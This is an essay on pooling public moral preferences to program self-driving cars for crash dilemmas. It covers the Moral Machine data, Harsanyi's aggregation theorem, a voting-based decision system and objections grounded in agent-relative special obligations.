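# Adding up people's moral preferences to decide how machines should act: utilitarian assumptions and agent-relative objections

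## Crash dilemmas and the preferences people state about them

A crash dilemma is a situation in which a self-driving car cannot avoid harming someone, and its program determines who is harmed. For example, a car's brakes may fail as it nears a crossing, so that it will kill two pedestrians if it stays on course, or its one passenger if it swerves into a concrete barrier. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair note in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (2024) that human drivers in such situations mostly react fast and on impulse. A manufacturer, by contrast, writes the car's program long before the crash and has time to think about what the car ought to do.

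Moral philosophers have no agreed answer for the manufacturer. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, describe the replies to the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total welfare, counting everyone equally, so they divert the trolley. Some deontologists, who think certain acts are wrong even when they do more good, say diverting it is wrong. A strict egalitarian should presumably toss a coin, since that gives each of the six people an even chance of surviving.

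Some researchers propose getting around the deadlock by asking a great many people what the car should do, then programming it to do what their combined answers favour. Whether this is a good idea depends a lot on what those people are reporting and how their answers are combined.

### Moral preferences, utilities and aggregation

A moral preference is a person's view of which outcome or action would be morally better. A personal preference is what someone wants for themselves, such as which car they would buy. One person's moral and personal preferences can conflict. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) found that people judged cars that minimise casualties to be the most moral, but preferred a car that protects its passenger for themselves. Accurate surveys about what a car should do and about what people will buy can therefore support different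 programs. The proposal to pool opinions relies on moral preferences.

To store such answers in a machine, researchers usually turn them into a utility, a number that represents how strongly a person prefers an outcome. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard approach, in which a function $u$ gives every case a number and the person prefers case $x$ to case $x'$ exactly when $u(x) > u(x')$. Researchers cannot observe $u$ directly, so they show the person pairs of cases, record the choices, and look for a function that would have produced them.

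Suppose the choices of one respondent, Ana, fit this function:

$$u = -1 \times (\text{number of deaths}) + 1.2 \times (\text{1 if the dead were crossing on red, otherwise 0})$$

If the two pedestrians had a green light, staying on course scores −2 and swerving scores −1, so Ana wants the car to swerve. If they were crossing on red, staying on course scores −2 + 1.2 = −0.8, so she wants the car to stay on course. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes a voting system built on real answers to crash dilemmas and uses a utility of this additive form, with one weight for each feature of the outcome.

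Despite its name, the utility function here is not utilitarian. Ana counts the red light against the pedestrians, which no utilitarian would do for its own sake, and the function can represent that view as easily as any other. Keswani and colleagues make the same point about people who rate a patient lower for past misbehaviour. The confusion comes from a second sense of "utility", in which the number measures how good an outcome is *for someone*. Ana's −0.8 does not measure this, since Ana is at home and the crash makes Ana neither better nor worse off.

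Aggregation is any rule that turns many people's preferences into one ranking or decision, and different rules can give different decisions. Suppose the pedestrians crossed on red, and 600 of 1,000 respondents share Ana's function while the other 400 only count deaths. A majority vote keeps the car on course, 600 to 400. Averaging the utilities makes the car swerve, because staying on course gets 0.6 × (−0.8) + 0.4 × (−2) = −1.28 and swerving gets −1. The minority wins because its members care more about the difference between the two outcomes, assuming that one unit of utility is worth the same on everyone's scale. If 900 people shared Ana's function, the average for staying on course would rise to −0.92 and both rules would keep the car on course.

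### Adding up welfare and adding up opinions

Pooling opinions differs from utilitarianism in whom it counts. A utilitarian adds up the welfare of everyone the crash affects, including the two pedestrians, the passenger, and whoever would grieve for them, whereas pooling adds up the opinions of the 1,000 people who answered the survey, none of whom is on the road. In the version with 900 people like Ana, the pooled opinions favour killing the two pedestrians, but saving them still gives the higher welfare total if the three people have about as much to lose as each other.

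Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, distinguish three kinds of preference that get mixed up. Welfare preferences concern only what is good for the person who has them. All-things-considered preferences also take in moral and social considerations. Elicited preferences are whatever a particular method of asking collects, and adding them up need not track anybody's welfare. Their example is a survey asking people whether they would personally enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, to which most say yes. That is decent evidence about the users' immediate welfare but poor evidence about whether the chatbot would be good overall, since nobody asked about the copyright holders.

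Crash dilemmas have the opposite mismatch. Respondents give moral opinions, and we need a further argument to draw conclusions from these about the welfare of people in crashes. Adding up the opinions will give the same result as adding up welfare if most respondents are utilitarians about crashes, which researchers can check.

### The Moral Machine experiment

Most of the evidence comes from one website, a "serious game" that Awad, Dsouza and colleagues describe in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018). They put it online in English in June 2016 and later translated it into nine more languages. A visitor sees two pictures of the same self-driving car with failed brakes. The car stays on course in one and swerves in the other, and each picture shows who dies. The visitor clicks on one picture to answer the question "What should the self-driving car do?"

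A session has 13 of these dilemmas. Each pits two groups of one to five characters against each other, drawn from 20 types that include a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, a male executive, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. One dilemma per session is entirely random. The other twelve include two each on gender, age, fitness, social status, species (people or pets) and number of lives. In all twelve, the site also randomly varies which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. That makes nine factors and about 26 million possible dilemmas.

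By the time of publication the site had collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, and Awad and colleagues put the number of people at over 2.3 million. For each factor they computed the probability that respondents spare characters with one attribute minus the probability that they spare characters with the opposite one, averaged over everything else in the scene. Paulo and colleagues give all nine figures:

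| Respondents tended to spare | over | Difference in probability |
|---|---|---|
| people | pets | 0.58 |
| more lives | fewer lives | 0.51 |
| the young | the elderly | 0.49 |
| pedestrians crossing legally | jaywalkers | 0.35 |
| people of higher social status | people of lower status | 0.35 |
| the fit | the less fit | 0.16 |
| women | men | 0.12 |
| pedestrians | passengers | 0.10 |
| whoever survives if the car stays on course | whoever survives if it swerves | 0.06 |

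A difference of 0.49 means that respondents spare the young over the elderly roughly three times in four, not that they value a young life three times as much as an old one. Noothigattu and colleagues warn against a similar mistake with kidney patients. If people pick the younger patient 90% of the time, they may all think that patient is worth only slightly more, rather than nine times as much.

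The respondents are partly utilitarian about crashes. They strongly prefer to save more lives, and a utilitarian could defend saving the young, who have more years to lose. The 0.35 effect for social status is much harder to defend on those grounds. It is as large as the effect for obeying the law, and it means that respondents tend to save an executive at a homeless person's expense. Anyone who wants to program cars from these data has to either accept that result or explain why some public preferences count and others don't. Awad and colleagues offer policymakers only the top three preferences, as "building blocks" for discussion. They point out that the third conflicts with the rules that a German government ethics commission proposed in 2017, which forbid distinctions by age.

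Preferences also differ between countries, which the averages don't show. Among the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, the researchers found three clusters, which they call Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young is much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster, mostly Latin America and places with French influence, has a weaker preference for people over pets and a stronger one for women and the fit. Among the 492,921 respondents who filled in a survey about themselves, some preferences varied in strength with age, education, gender, income, politics and religion, but none reversed. All respondents chose to visit the site, so, as the researchers acknowledge, the sample doesn't represent any country's population.

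Another worry is that the Moral Machine site makes people choose between two groups. As Paulo and colleagues recount, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020) ran similar surveys with a third option, which was to treat both groups equally. In their second survey, of 843 Americans, 61.1% took that option when the choice was between young and old, and only 38.8% wanted to save the young. By contrast, 81.6% still preferred to save more lives. The Moral Machine team replied that the site had let visitors use sliders to correct a summary of their choices, and that the strong preferences, including the one for the young, remained after the corrections. Paulo and colleagues suspect that people don't like to contradict what they have just clicked, which seems right. They also note that "equally" could mean ignoring age or tossing a coin. The preference for saving more lives looks solid either way, but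 the preference for saving the young may be due in large part to the lack of a third option.

The site also never varied the respondent's relationship to the characters, and this omission matters most for what follows. Every character is a stranger, never the respondent's child, spouse or friend. Awad and colleagues list this among the simplifications they had to make, and add that their earlier work found no strong effect of such relationships on moral preferences. Savulescu and colleagues cite smaller trolley studies in which many people do put relatives before strangers. The 40 million decisions can't settle which is right, because they record how people judge between strangers, not how a parent would judge if their daughter were the passenger.

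Researchers still use the results. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) treats each country as a single voter, with 24 weights learned from its residents' answers. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) scores language models, the systems behind chatbots, by how far their nine numbers are from the nine human averages.

### Three assumptions about preferences

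Anyone who turns clicks on a website into a rule for cars has to assume that the preferences behind the clicks are fixed and independent, and that a survey can assess them out of context. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find much the same assumptions throughout AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. They describe these assumed preferences as "static", "asocial" and "acontextual".

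A preference is fixed if the person would give the same answer to the same dilemma next year, or after seeing other dilemmas first. The proposal needs something like fixed preferences because the manufacturer collects the answers now and the car acts on them later. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that preferences in general change with development, context and experience, so answers collected at one time can misrepresent a person's long-term commitments. The Moral Machine provides almost no direct test of whether preferences are fixed, because it has 26 million possible dilemmas and a visitor almost never sees the same one twice. A weaker assumption might be enough, though. If individuals' answers vary at random, the changes may cancel out and leave the total the same, but a shift that everyone shares would change it.

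Independence covers two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that my moral preferences would stay the same if my neighbours' preferences or the norms around me were different. The second is that each feature of a case adds or subtracts the same amount whatever else is in the scene. Ana's function treats features this way, giving the red light a weight of 1.2 whether the pedestrians are two adults or two toddlers. Many people would hold crossing on red against an adult but not against a toddler, and no single weight for the red light can express that.

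Finally, a preference is assessable out of context if people would stand by their survey answer in the real situation. Moral Machine visitors answer at a screen, with as much time as they like, no personal risk, and complete certainty about who will die. Awad and colleagues call that certainty technologically unrealistic but say they needed it to keep the project manageable. A real car would have to rely on probabilities, and the people in and around it would be at risk.

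### Three positions

People who agree that someone must write the rule in advance still disagree about where it should come from. Defenders of aggregation say the car should do whatever the pooled moral preferences of many people favour, because no moral theory has enough support to replace those preferences. Others defend special obligations, the duties people owe to particular others because of a relationship, promise or role. They reply that some reasons are agent-relative, meaning that they refer back to the person who has them. A mother, for example, may have a reason to save her own child that strangers don't share and that pooled preferences leave out. A third group would have people choose the rule behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing whether they will be the passenger, one of the pedestrians, or the mother of one of them.

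## The case for adding up everyone's preferences

A manufacturer has to put some rule into the car, but moral philosophers don't agree on one. *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems* (Greene, Rossi and colleagues, 2016) finds problems with each of the three main Western traditions as a guide for machines. Deontological rules such as "don't kill" are easy to program but rigid. Consequentialist principles, which tell the machine to bring about the best overall results, require complex calculations that may go wrong. Virtue ethics would have the machine acquire a good character through long training, but nobody can say exactly what the trainer should reward. A machine also has to understand a good deal before it can follow any of these traditions, since it can't obey "don't kill" without recognising which of its movements would kill. Machines have become much better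 at this since 2016, but the disagreement between the traditions hasn't narrowed.

AI researchers are used to building on a general theory. Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017), in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of decision theory, where an improved planning algorithm can be used in many applications. They know of no counterpart for moral decisions, and Conitzer makes the same complaint in *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?* They suggest that researchers find out how much different people value different moral factors, build a model of each person's values, and combine the models' choices by a vote, rather than insist on one true answer.

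Pooling also treats people as equals, because each person's vote counts once. A company that programmed its cars with Kant's ethics, or Bentham's, would impose one group's moral view on everyone else. Savulescu and colleagues add that moral theories rest partly on intuitions about cases. Relying on theory therefore means relying on the intuitions of a few philosophers, whose lives may be unusual and whose judgments shift with the framing of a case too.

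Finally, a crowd may judge better than its members. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that "idiosyncratic moral mistakes" cancel out when many people's views are combined. Suppose a dilemma has a correct answer, and each person has a 60% chance of finding it, independently of everyone else. The majority of 101 people is then right about 98% of the time. The argument works only if there is a correct answer, though people need not agree on what makes it correct. It also requires that people's mistakes be independent. If a shared bias lowers each person's chance of being right to 40%, the majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time. Only experiments can show whether people's mistakes about crashes are independent or shared.

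Equal treatment and error-cancelling are compatible with a majority vote, an average of utilities and many other rules, and these rules can give different results. Defenders of pooling can cite a theorem from economics as a reason to add up utilities in particular.

### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

The economist Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, argued that a few assumptions about rational choice leave room for only one kind of rule, a weighted sum of individual utilities. The assumptions concern lotteries, meaning options with uncertain outcomes, such as a program that has a 10% chance of killing a pedestrian and a 90% chance of harming nobody. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out three premises:

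- Each person's ranking of lotteries, from better to worse for that person, obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The overall ranking, from better to worse all things considered, obeys them too.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Economists call this the Pareto principle.

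The axioms require a complete and consistent ranking, plus two conditions that *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* describes, independence and continuity. Independence means that if one lottery is better than another, adding the same chance of a third lottery to both doesn't change which is better. Continuity means, roughly, that no outcome is so good or so bad that the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone who obeys the axioms ranks lotteries as if they gave each outcome a number and compared the probability-weighted averages. Economists call these numbers von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.

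From these premises it follows that the overall ranking has the form

$$W = a_1u_1 + a_2u_2 + \dots + a_nu_n + b$$

where $u_1$ is the first person's utility, $a_1$ is a positive weight, and so on for all $n$ people. The constant $b$ makes no difference to the ranking.

By the Pareto principle, two lotteries that are equally good for every person are equally good overall, so $W$ can depend only on the list of individual utilities. If two lotteries are mixed half and half, each person's utility for the mixture is halfway between their utilities for the two lotteries, and $W$ for the mixture is likewise halfway between its two values. The same holds for any other proportions. $W$ must therefore be a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant.

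Rules other than adding up preferences can choose an option that everyone affected considers worse. Suppose Ben and Cara are both in the path of a car, and each rates being unhurt at 10, a serious injury at 3 and death at 0. Program A seriously injures both. Program B kills one and leaves the other unhurt, and each is equally likely to die. Program B has an expected value of 5 for each of them and program A only 3, so both prefer program B. An engineer who judges every outcome by how its worst-off person fares will still pick program A, against both their wishes, because program B always leaves someone at 0. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about an AI that would act for all of humanity, explains more generally that such an AI can choose what is worse for everyone if it obeys the expected utility axioms but uses any rule other than a weighted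 sum.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Multiplying all of Ben's utilities by ten describes Ben's preferences equally well, and dividing Ben's weight by ten then keeps the overall ranking the same. So "equal weights" has no meaning without a way to compare Ben's scale with Cara's. Harsanyi argues for equal weights separately, by considering what a person would choose given an equal chance of being anyone.

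Critics have also attacked the premises. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, mention Peter Diamond's 1967 objection that the axioms may not suit an overall ranking. Suppose a hospital has one kidney, and it would be equally good to give it to Ben or to Cara. The independence axiom implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving the kidney to Ben, yet many people think the coin toss is fairer. The strict egalitarian who tosses a coin in the trolley case has the same objection to Harsanyi.

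### Does the sum measure welfare?

Harsanyi thought the theorem justified utilitarianism. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities describe people's preferences between lotteries and may not measure how well off anyone is. Suppose Dana is indifferent between living 20 more years for certain and a coin toss between 50 more years and immediate death. If immediate death has a utility of 0 and 50 years has a utility of 1, then 20 years has a utility of 0.5. But if every year would be equally good for Dana, 20 years contain only 0.4 of the welfare of 50. Dana's utilities reflect caution as well as welfare, so adding them to other people's doesn't give total welfare. Fleurbaey and Mongin quote Sen's verdict that the theorem "does not yield utilitarianism as such", only linearity.

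Weymark argues that even the linearity is a matter of convention. The axioms concern which lotteries people prefer, and many different sets of numbers can represent the same preferences. If each person's utility $u$ is positive, we can replace it with its square, $w = u^2$. The overall ranking stays the same, but it is now expressed as a sum of square roots, $\sqrt{w}$. If $w$ is the true measure of welfare, the ranking is prioritarian rather than utilitarian, meaning that it gives extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off.

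Fleurbaey and Mongin answer by imagining an old-fashioned utilitarian who ranks outcomes that involve no risk by adding up welfare, on whatever scale welfare really has. They suppose that this person can extend the ranking to lotteries while respecting Harsanyi's premises. Harsanyi's theorem then implies that the ranking follows a weighted sum of people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, while by assumption it also follows the sum of their welfare. If the possible outcomes are varied enough, both can be true only if each person's utility is a straight-line function of their welfare. Anyone who accepts the premises, utilitarian or not, must therefore rank outcomes by a weighted sum of welfare. The weights may be unequal, which Fleurbaey and Mongin admit is a weakness from a utilitarian point of view.

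By their argument, a utilitarian who thinks Dana's years are all equally good has to say that the coin toss is better for Dana than 20 certain years, even though Dana is indifferent. That means giving up the Pareto principle as applied to people's own preferences about risk. Fleurbaey and Mongin treat this as a serious way to resist the theorem, but point out that anyone who takes it concedes that the theorem is relevant to utilitarianism.

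Greaves doubts there was ever a second quantity for Harsanyi to confuse with utility. Before decision theory, utilitarians talked about well-being without fixing how much better one life was than another, so the word didn't refer to a single scale. On this view, Harsanyi made a vague idea precise, and the dispute is "a semantic storm in a teacup". This seems right about the nineteenth-century utilitarians but is less convincing about Dana, because "every year would be equally good" sounds like a claim that could be true whatever Dana thinks about coin tosses.

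Even if the replies succeed, they offer little help to someone who wants to pool survey answers. Harsanyi adds up how good outcomes are for the people who live through them, while the Moral Machine collected opinions about strangers. His mathematics still gives a weighted sum of those opinions if each respondent's moral ranking obeys the axioms and the car should prefer one action to another whenever everyone judges it morally better. But researchers would have to ask people about lotteries to find the utilities in that sum, and the site showed only certain deaths. Anyone who adds up its answers has to get the size of each person's utilities from somewhere else.

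### A voting system built from Moral Machine answers

Noothigattu and colleagues built a working program based on the idea of models that vote. They used an earlier snapshot of the Moral Machine data, with 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each. They intend the system for cases where every technical way of avoiding a crash has failed and the law doesn't settle what to do.

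The program uses people's choices between pairs of outcomes as its data. It describes each outcome with 23 numbers, which record whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, how many there are of each of 20 character types, and how many there are in total. The numbers omit how likely someone is to die and how badly the crash would hurt them, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. So the system assumes from the start that a survey can assess preferences out of context.

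Next, the program models each voter. Voter $i$'s score for an outcome $x$ is $\beta_i \cdot x$, a weighted sum like Ana's utility function but with 23 weights. This model relies on independence in both senses. Each feature adds to the score separately, though Greene and colleagues warn that features often interact in practice, and describe alternatives that add up scores for small groups of features. The program also works out each voter's weights from that voter's answers alone, so it does not model the influence of neighbours or norms.

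People don't always choose the outcome with the higher score, so the model adds noise. When a voter compares two outcomes, the utility of each is its score plus a random amount from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a variance of ½. The difference between the two random amounts has a variance of 1, and the probability that the voter prefers $x$ to $z$ is

$$P(x \text{ over } z) = \Phi(\beta_i \cdot x - \beta_i \cdot z)$$

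where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 84%, and a deficit of 3 gives about 0.1%. The program then looks for the weights that make the voter's actual answers most probable, a method that statisticians call maximum likelihood. Here the system assumes that preferences are fixed. A voter has one set of weights for good, and if they answer differently on Tuesday than on Monday, the model puts the change down to noise.

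Fourteen answers are too few to determine a voter's 23 weights. Noothigattu and colleagues simulated 20 voters judging options with 10 features, and checked how often a vote using the fitted weights picked the same winner out of five options as a vote using the true weights. The winners matched 84.3% of the time with 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4% with 100. With 20 features, they matched 74.6% and 88.2% of the time. Visitors to the real site gave fewer answers about more features, so their individual models are probably less accurate than any of the simulated ones. The researchers expect much of the noise to cancel out across voters, and it is possible to collect better data. Some of them also worked on a similar system for allocating donated food in Pittsburgh, where the voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the models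 predicted their answers about 90% of the time.

Consulting 1.3 million models in an emergency would take too long, so the researchers combine them in advance by taking the mean of everyone's weights. Ideally the combined model would reproduce the average of the voters' choice probabilities, but there is no simple formula for that. They instead aim to match the average of the voters' utilities, and prove that the mean weights do this best.

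On the road, the car only has to score the available options with the mean weights and pick the highest. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the choice of voting rule hardly matters here, although different rules can normally elect different winners. The top-scoring option will always be among the winners under any rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never counts a rise in someone's ranking against an option. This is because, if option $a$ scores higher than option $b$, any ranking with $a$ above $b$ is at least as probable as the same ranking with the two swapped. Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022), in *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, get similar results from weaker definitions of what it takes for one option to beat another. They suggest that a designer can cite the good properties of all these rules to justify the car's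 decision.

That justification is weaker than it sounds. The rules agree because they are all applied to the combined model, which represents the whole public as one person with noisy opinions. Averaging has already removed the disagreements between voters by that stage.

### When the mean overrules the majority

Suppose again that the car will kill two pedestrians if it stays on course and its one passenger if it swerves. The only features are total deaths and passenger deaths, so staying on course is (2, 0) and swerving is (1, 1). Two voters care only about total deaths and have weights (−1, 0). A third also strongly objects to killing passengers and has weights (−1, −4).

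| | Weights | Score for staying on course | Score for swerving | Probability of preferring to swerve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First voter | (−1, 0) | −2 | −1 | 84% |
| Second voter | (−1, 0) | −2 | −1 | 84% |
| Third voter | (−1, −4) | −2 | −5 | 0.1% |
| Mean weights | (−1, −1.33) | −2 | −2.33 | 37% |

With the mean weights, staying on course scores higher, so the car spares the passenger and kills the two pedestrians, although two of the three voters would have it swerve. Averaging the voters' probabilities instead favors swerving, at about 56%. The third voter outweighs the other two under the mean weights because a voter's weights can lower a score without limit, whereas a probability can't go below zero.

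In this model, the size of a voter's weights depends on how consistently they choose between pairs of pictures, which is only indirect evidence of how much they care. This weakens the defense that the third voter should have more influence because they care more. Suppose the first two voters kept the same opinion but answered more consistently, so that their weights doubled to (−2, 0). The mean weights would then be (−1.67, −1.33), staying on course would score −3.33, swerving would score −3, and the car would swerve even though no voter had changed sides. This undermines the claim that pooling counts everyone equally, since a decisive person gets more say than a hesitant one. Researchers could rescale everyone's weights to the same overall size, which would also make the car swerve in the original example, but they would need a moral argument for doing so.

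Such conflicts seem to be rare in the real data. Noothigattu and colleagues compared the system's choices in 3,000 test dilemmas with the results of a Borda vote, in which each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it. With two options, a Borda vote is the same as a majority vote. The system and the vote agreed 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten.

These percentages measure how well the mean weights stand in for the individual models, not how often the car does the right thing. The votes came from the fitted models because nobody knows how 1.3 million people would have voted on a new dilemma. The agreement could be just as high if the models misdescribed the voters, or if the voters had monstrous opinions.

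### Public preferences as evidence

A car that did whatever the public prefers could be unfair to minorities, and few people would want one. Noothigattu and colleagues ask whether gender and profession should help determine who lives. They hope to add legal and ethical principles over time and use the public's choice where those principles don't settle the matter. Greene and colleagues had already warned that pooling preferences alone may produce results that violate ethical principles. They want firm principles to limit what the pooled preferences can decide.

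Savulescu and colleagues defend a weaker role for public preferences, as evidence for policymakers to filter and weigh. Moral Machine visitors never had to say whether they would save members of their own ethnic group first. Many people probably would, and Savulescu and colleagues think policymakers should ignore that preference however strong it is. They still want policymakers to consider the public's views, because widely shared intuitions are some evidence about what is right and because public support counts in favour of a policy in a democracy.

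They call their procedure "collective reflective equilibrium in practice". The philosopher John Rawls described reflective equilibrium as the state one person reaches by adjusting their judgments about cases and their general principles until the two fit together. The collective version takes its judgments from surveys and citizens' juries. A group that may include policymakers, ethicists, lawyers, scientists and members of the public then compares these judgments with several moral theories, without trying to settle which theory is true.

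Before the comparison, the group discards preferences that depend on the wording or order of the questions, or that come from an unrepresentative sample. It also gives more weight to what people do than to what they say. For example, fewer than 45% of pregnant women in one survey said they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but over 90% of women who receive the diagnosis do so. Giving more weight to behavior is risky for crash dilemmas, because the car people buy may reflect their personal preferences instead of their moral ones.

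Savulescu and colleagues judge that the Moral Machine data mostly pass the screening, partly because people who read descriptions of the dilemmas answered much like people who saw pictures. They then compare some of the preferences with three theories: utilitarianism, a Kantian view on which nobody may sacrifice some people's rights for the good of others, and contractualism, which favours rules that people would choose without knowing their own position. None of the three supports saving women over men, so policymakers should dismiss that preference.

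Saving the greater number has stronger support, from utilitarianism, contractualism and nearly everyone else. In a survey about rationing intensive care for newborns, 107 of 109 people chose to save five lives over one, and the other two wanted to toss a coin. Savulescu and colleagues conclude that there is a strong case for letting this preference shape policy, even though a strict Kantian would object.

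Age is a harder case. Utilitarians and contractualists could both favour the young, but people in the same survey tended to prefer a coin toss between an infant who would live to 40 and one who would live to 41. Perhaps a car should consider age only when the difference is large. For disability, much depends on how much a particular disability worsens someone's life, which Savulescu and colleagues say needs more research.

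This is more defensible than letting the models vote, because it gives policymakers a reason to reject preferences that nobody can justify. But it no longer avoids the disagreement between moral theories. The preference for saving more lives is accepted partly because two of the three theories support it, which is close to holding a vote among theories. Using two Kantian theories and one utilitarian theory might give a different answer. Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready method for cases where some theories support a fairly widespread intuition and others don't, which include many of the interesting cases.

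### Pooled judgments in language models

Developers of language models already pool human judgments on a large scale through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a model and say which is better. The developers fit a scoring function to these comparisons, then train the model to produce answers that score highly. This closely resembles the voting system for cars. One difference is that developers usually fit a single scoring function to everyone's comparisons at once, and so treat disagreement between people as noise.

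Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that such training is a form of social choice even when developers don't describe it that way. Someone has to decide whose judgments count, how to collect them and how to combine them, and these are all moral decisions. Pooling judgments therefore makes the moral questions harder to see without answering them. One of their examples is a program that decides whether to censor the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child in the Vietnam War. The decision involves protecting children, preserving the historical record and respecting the dignity of the woman in the picture, who is still alive. If developers polled people, each respondent would weigh these considerations privately, and the developers would see only the votes.

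Work from 2026 makes some of these choices more visible. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* gives each country one vote, so a small country has as much influence as a large one. This is an explicit decision about who counts, and it is hard to see how survey results could have settled it. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* scores a language model higher if it shares the average respondent's preference for people of higher social status.

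## The case for agent-relative obligations

Each pooling method described so far produces a single ranking of outcomes, which the car follows no matter whose child is on the crossing. Defenders of special obligations object that a ranking shared by everyone cannot reflect a parent's reason to save their own child.

### Reasons that refer back to the person who has them

Thomas Nagel calls a reason agent-relative if its general form includes "an essential reference to the person who has it", and agent-neutral if it doesn't (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations*). Suppose Ella could pull a child out of the path of a car. The fact that the child would live is an agent-neutral reason to do it, and anyone close enough has the same reason. If the child is Ella's daughter, she also has an agent-relative reason.

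Nagel originally drew the distinction with a variable, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* explains. Adapted to this case, with $p$ for any person and $A$ for any action, the two principles are:

- If $A$ would save a child, $p$ has a reason to do $A$.
- If $A$ would save $p$'s child, $p$ has a reason to do $A$.

Only the second has $p$ in its condition, so only it gives different people different things to do. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) describes the same distinction in terms of aims. Everyone can share the aim that children don't starve, but the aim that *my* children don't starve is different for each parent.

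The second principle is still universal because it applies to every parent and doesn't name any particular person. Ella can accept it without thinking that her daughter matters more than other children. Scheffler (2004), in *Projects, Relationships, and Reasons*, argues that this kind of partiality is compatible with any reasonable understanding of the universality of ethics.

People sometimes confuse having an agent-relative reason with being well placed to help. Someone on a riverbank ought to help a drowning man whom people at home can't help, but anyone else on the bank would have the same duty, so the reason is agent-neutral. Friendship gives agent-relative reasons. Ella has a reason to help her friend that a rich stranger lacks, even if the stranger is better placed to help.

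### Permissions, obligations and constraints

Suppose Ella has time to save either her own daughter or two other children. Someone might hold that she is permitted to save her daughter but would do nothing wrong by saving the other two. Scheffler defended permissions like this in the 1980s. But if Ella has a special obligation to her daughter, she ought to save her, and would wrong her daughter by saving the other two instead.

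A constraint limits what Ella may do to anyone. A constraint against killing would forbid her to push a bystander in front of the car, even if that were the only way to save her daughter. Most philosophers treat constraints as agent-relative too. On this view, Ella must not kill one person even to stop two other people from each killing someone, so her aim is to avoid killing anyone herself rather than to minimize the number of killings. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Duties of special relationship*, point out that we owe special obligations only to people we have a relationship with, whereas constraints forbid torturing or unjustly killing anyone.

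A parent who is obliged to favour her child might be failing that child if she leaves a self-driving car's choices to an impartial program, whereas she would do nothing wrong if she were merely permitted to favour the child. The case against pooling people's moral preferences is therefore much stronger if the obligation is real.

### Why family ties might create obligations

For a utilitarian, it makes no difference in itself that someone is your friend or daughter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on special obligations illustrates this with a choice between giving $x$ units of good to a friend and $x + 1$ units to a stranger. If nothing else is at stake, the utilitarian has to help the stranger. Most people disagree, just as they think it wrong to break a promise merely because doing so would produce slightly more good.

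Bernard Williams gave the best-known version of this complaint. A man can save only one of two people in danger, and one of them is his wife. Williams said that if the man needed to justify saving her by arguing that morality permits a husband to save his wife in such situations, he would have "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped that being his wife was reason enough. *The Alienation Objection*, part of an online textbook on utilitarianism, describes the broader charge that impartial theories alienate people from their loved ones by putting the greater good above every other motive.

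Williams's complaint is about how people think, so it is an awkward argument for special obligations. A husband who recalls that he has a special obligation to his wife also has one thought too many. The complaint applies even less well to cars, since nobody hopes that a car's program will save them out of love. To show that pooling preferences leaves out a moral reason, defenders of these obligations need an argument that relationships create reasons regardless of what anyone is thinking.

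Scheffler argued in 1997 that people have good reason to value some relationships for their own sake, not just for the benefits they bring. Part of valuing a relationship in this way is seeing it as a source of reasons. If Ella said she valued being a mother but saw no more reason to help her daughter than to help any other child, we would doubt that she valued it. Scheffler concludes that people have good reason to see themselves as having special obligations, whether or not they chose the relationship.

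The argument may imply too many obligations. The encyclopedia entry imagines a West Side Reading Group that counts everyone in the neighbourhood as a member. A well-read resident might have good reason to value the group, but would hardly violate an obligation by skipping its meetings. Scheffler may not have this kind of relationship in mind, but then defenders of the argument need to say which kinds create obligations.

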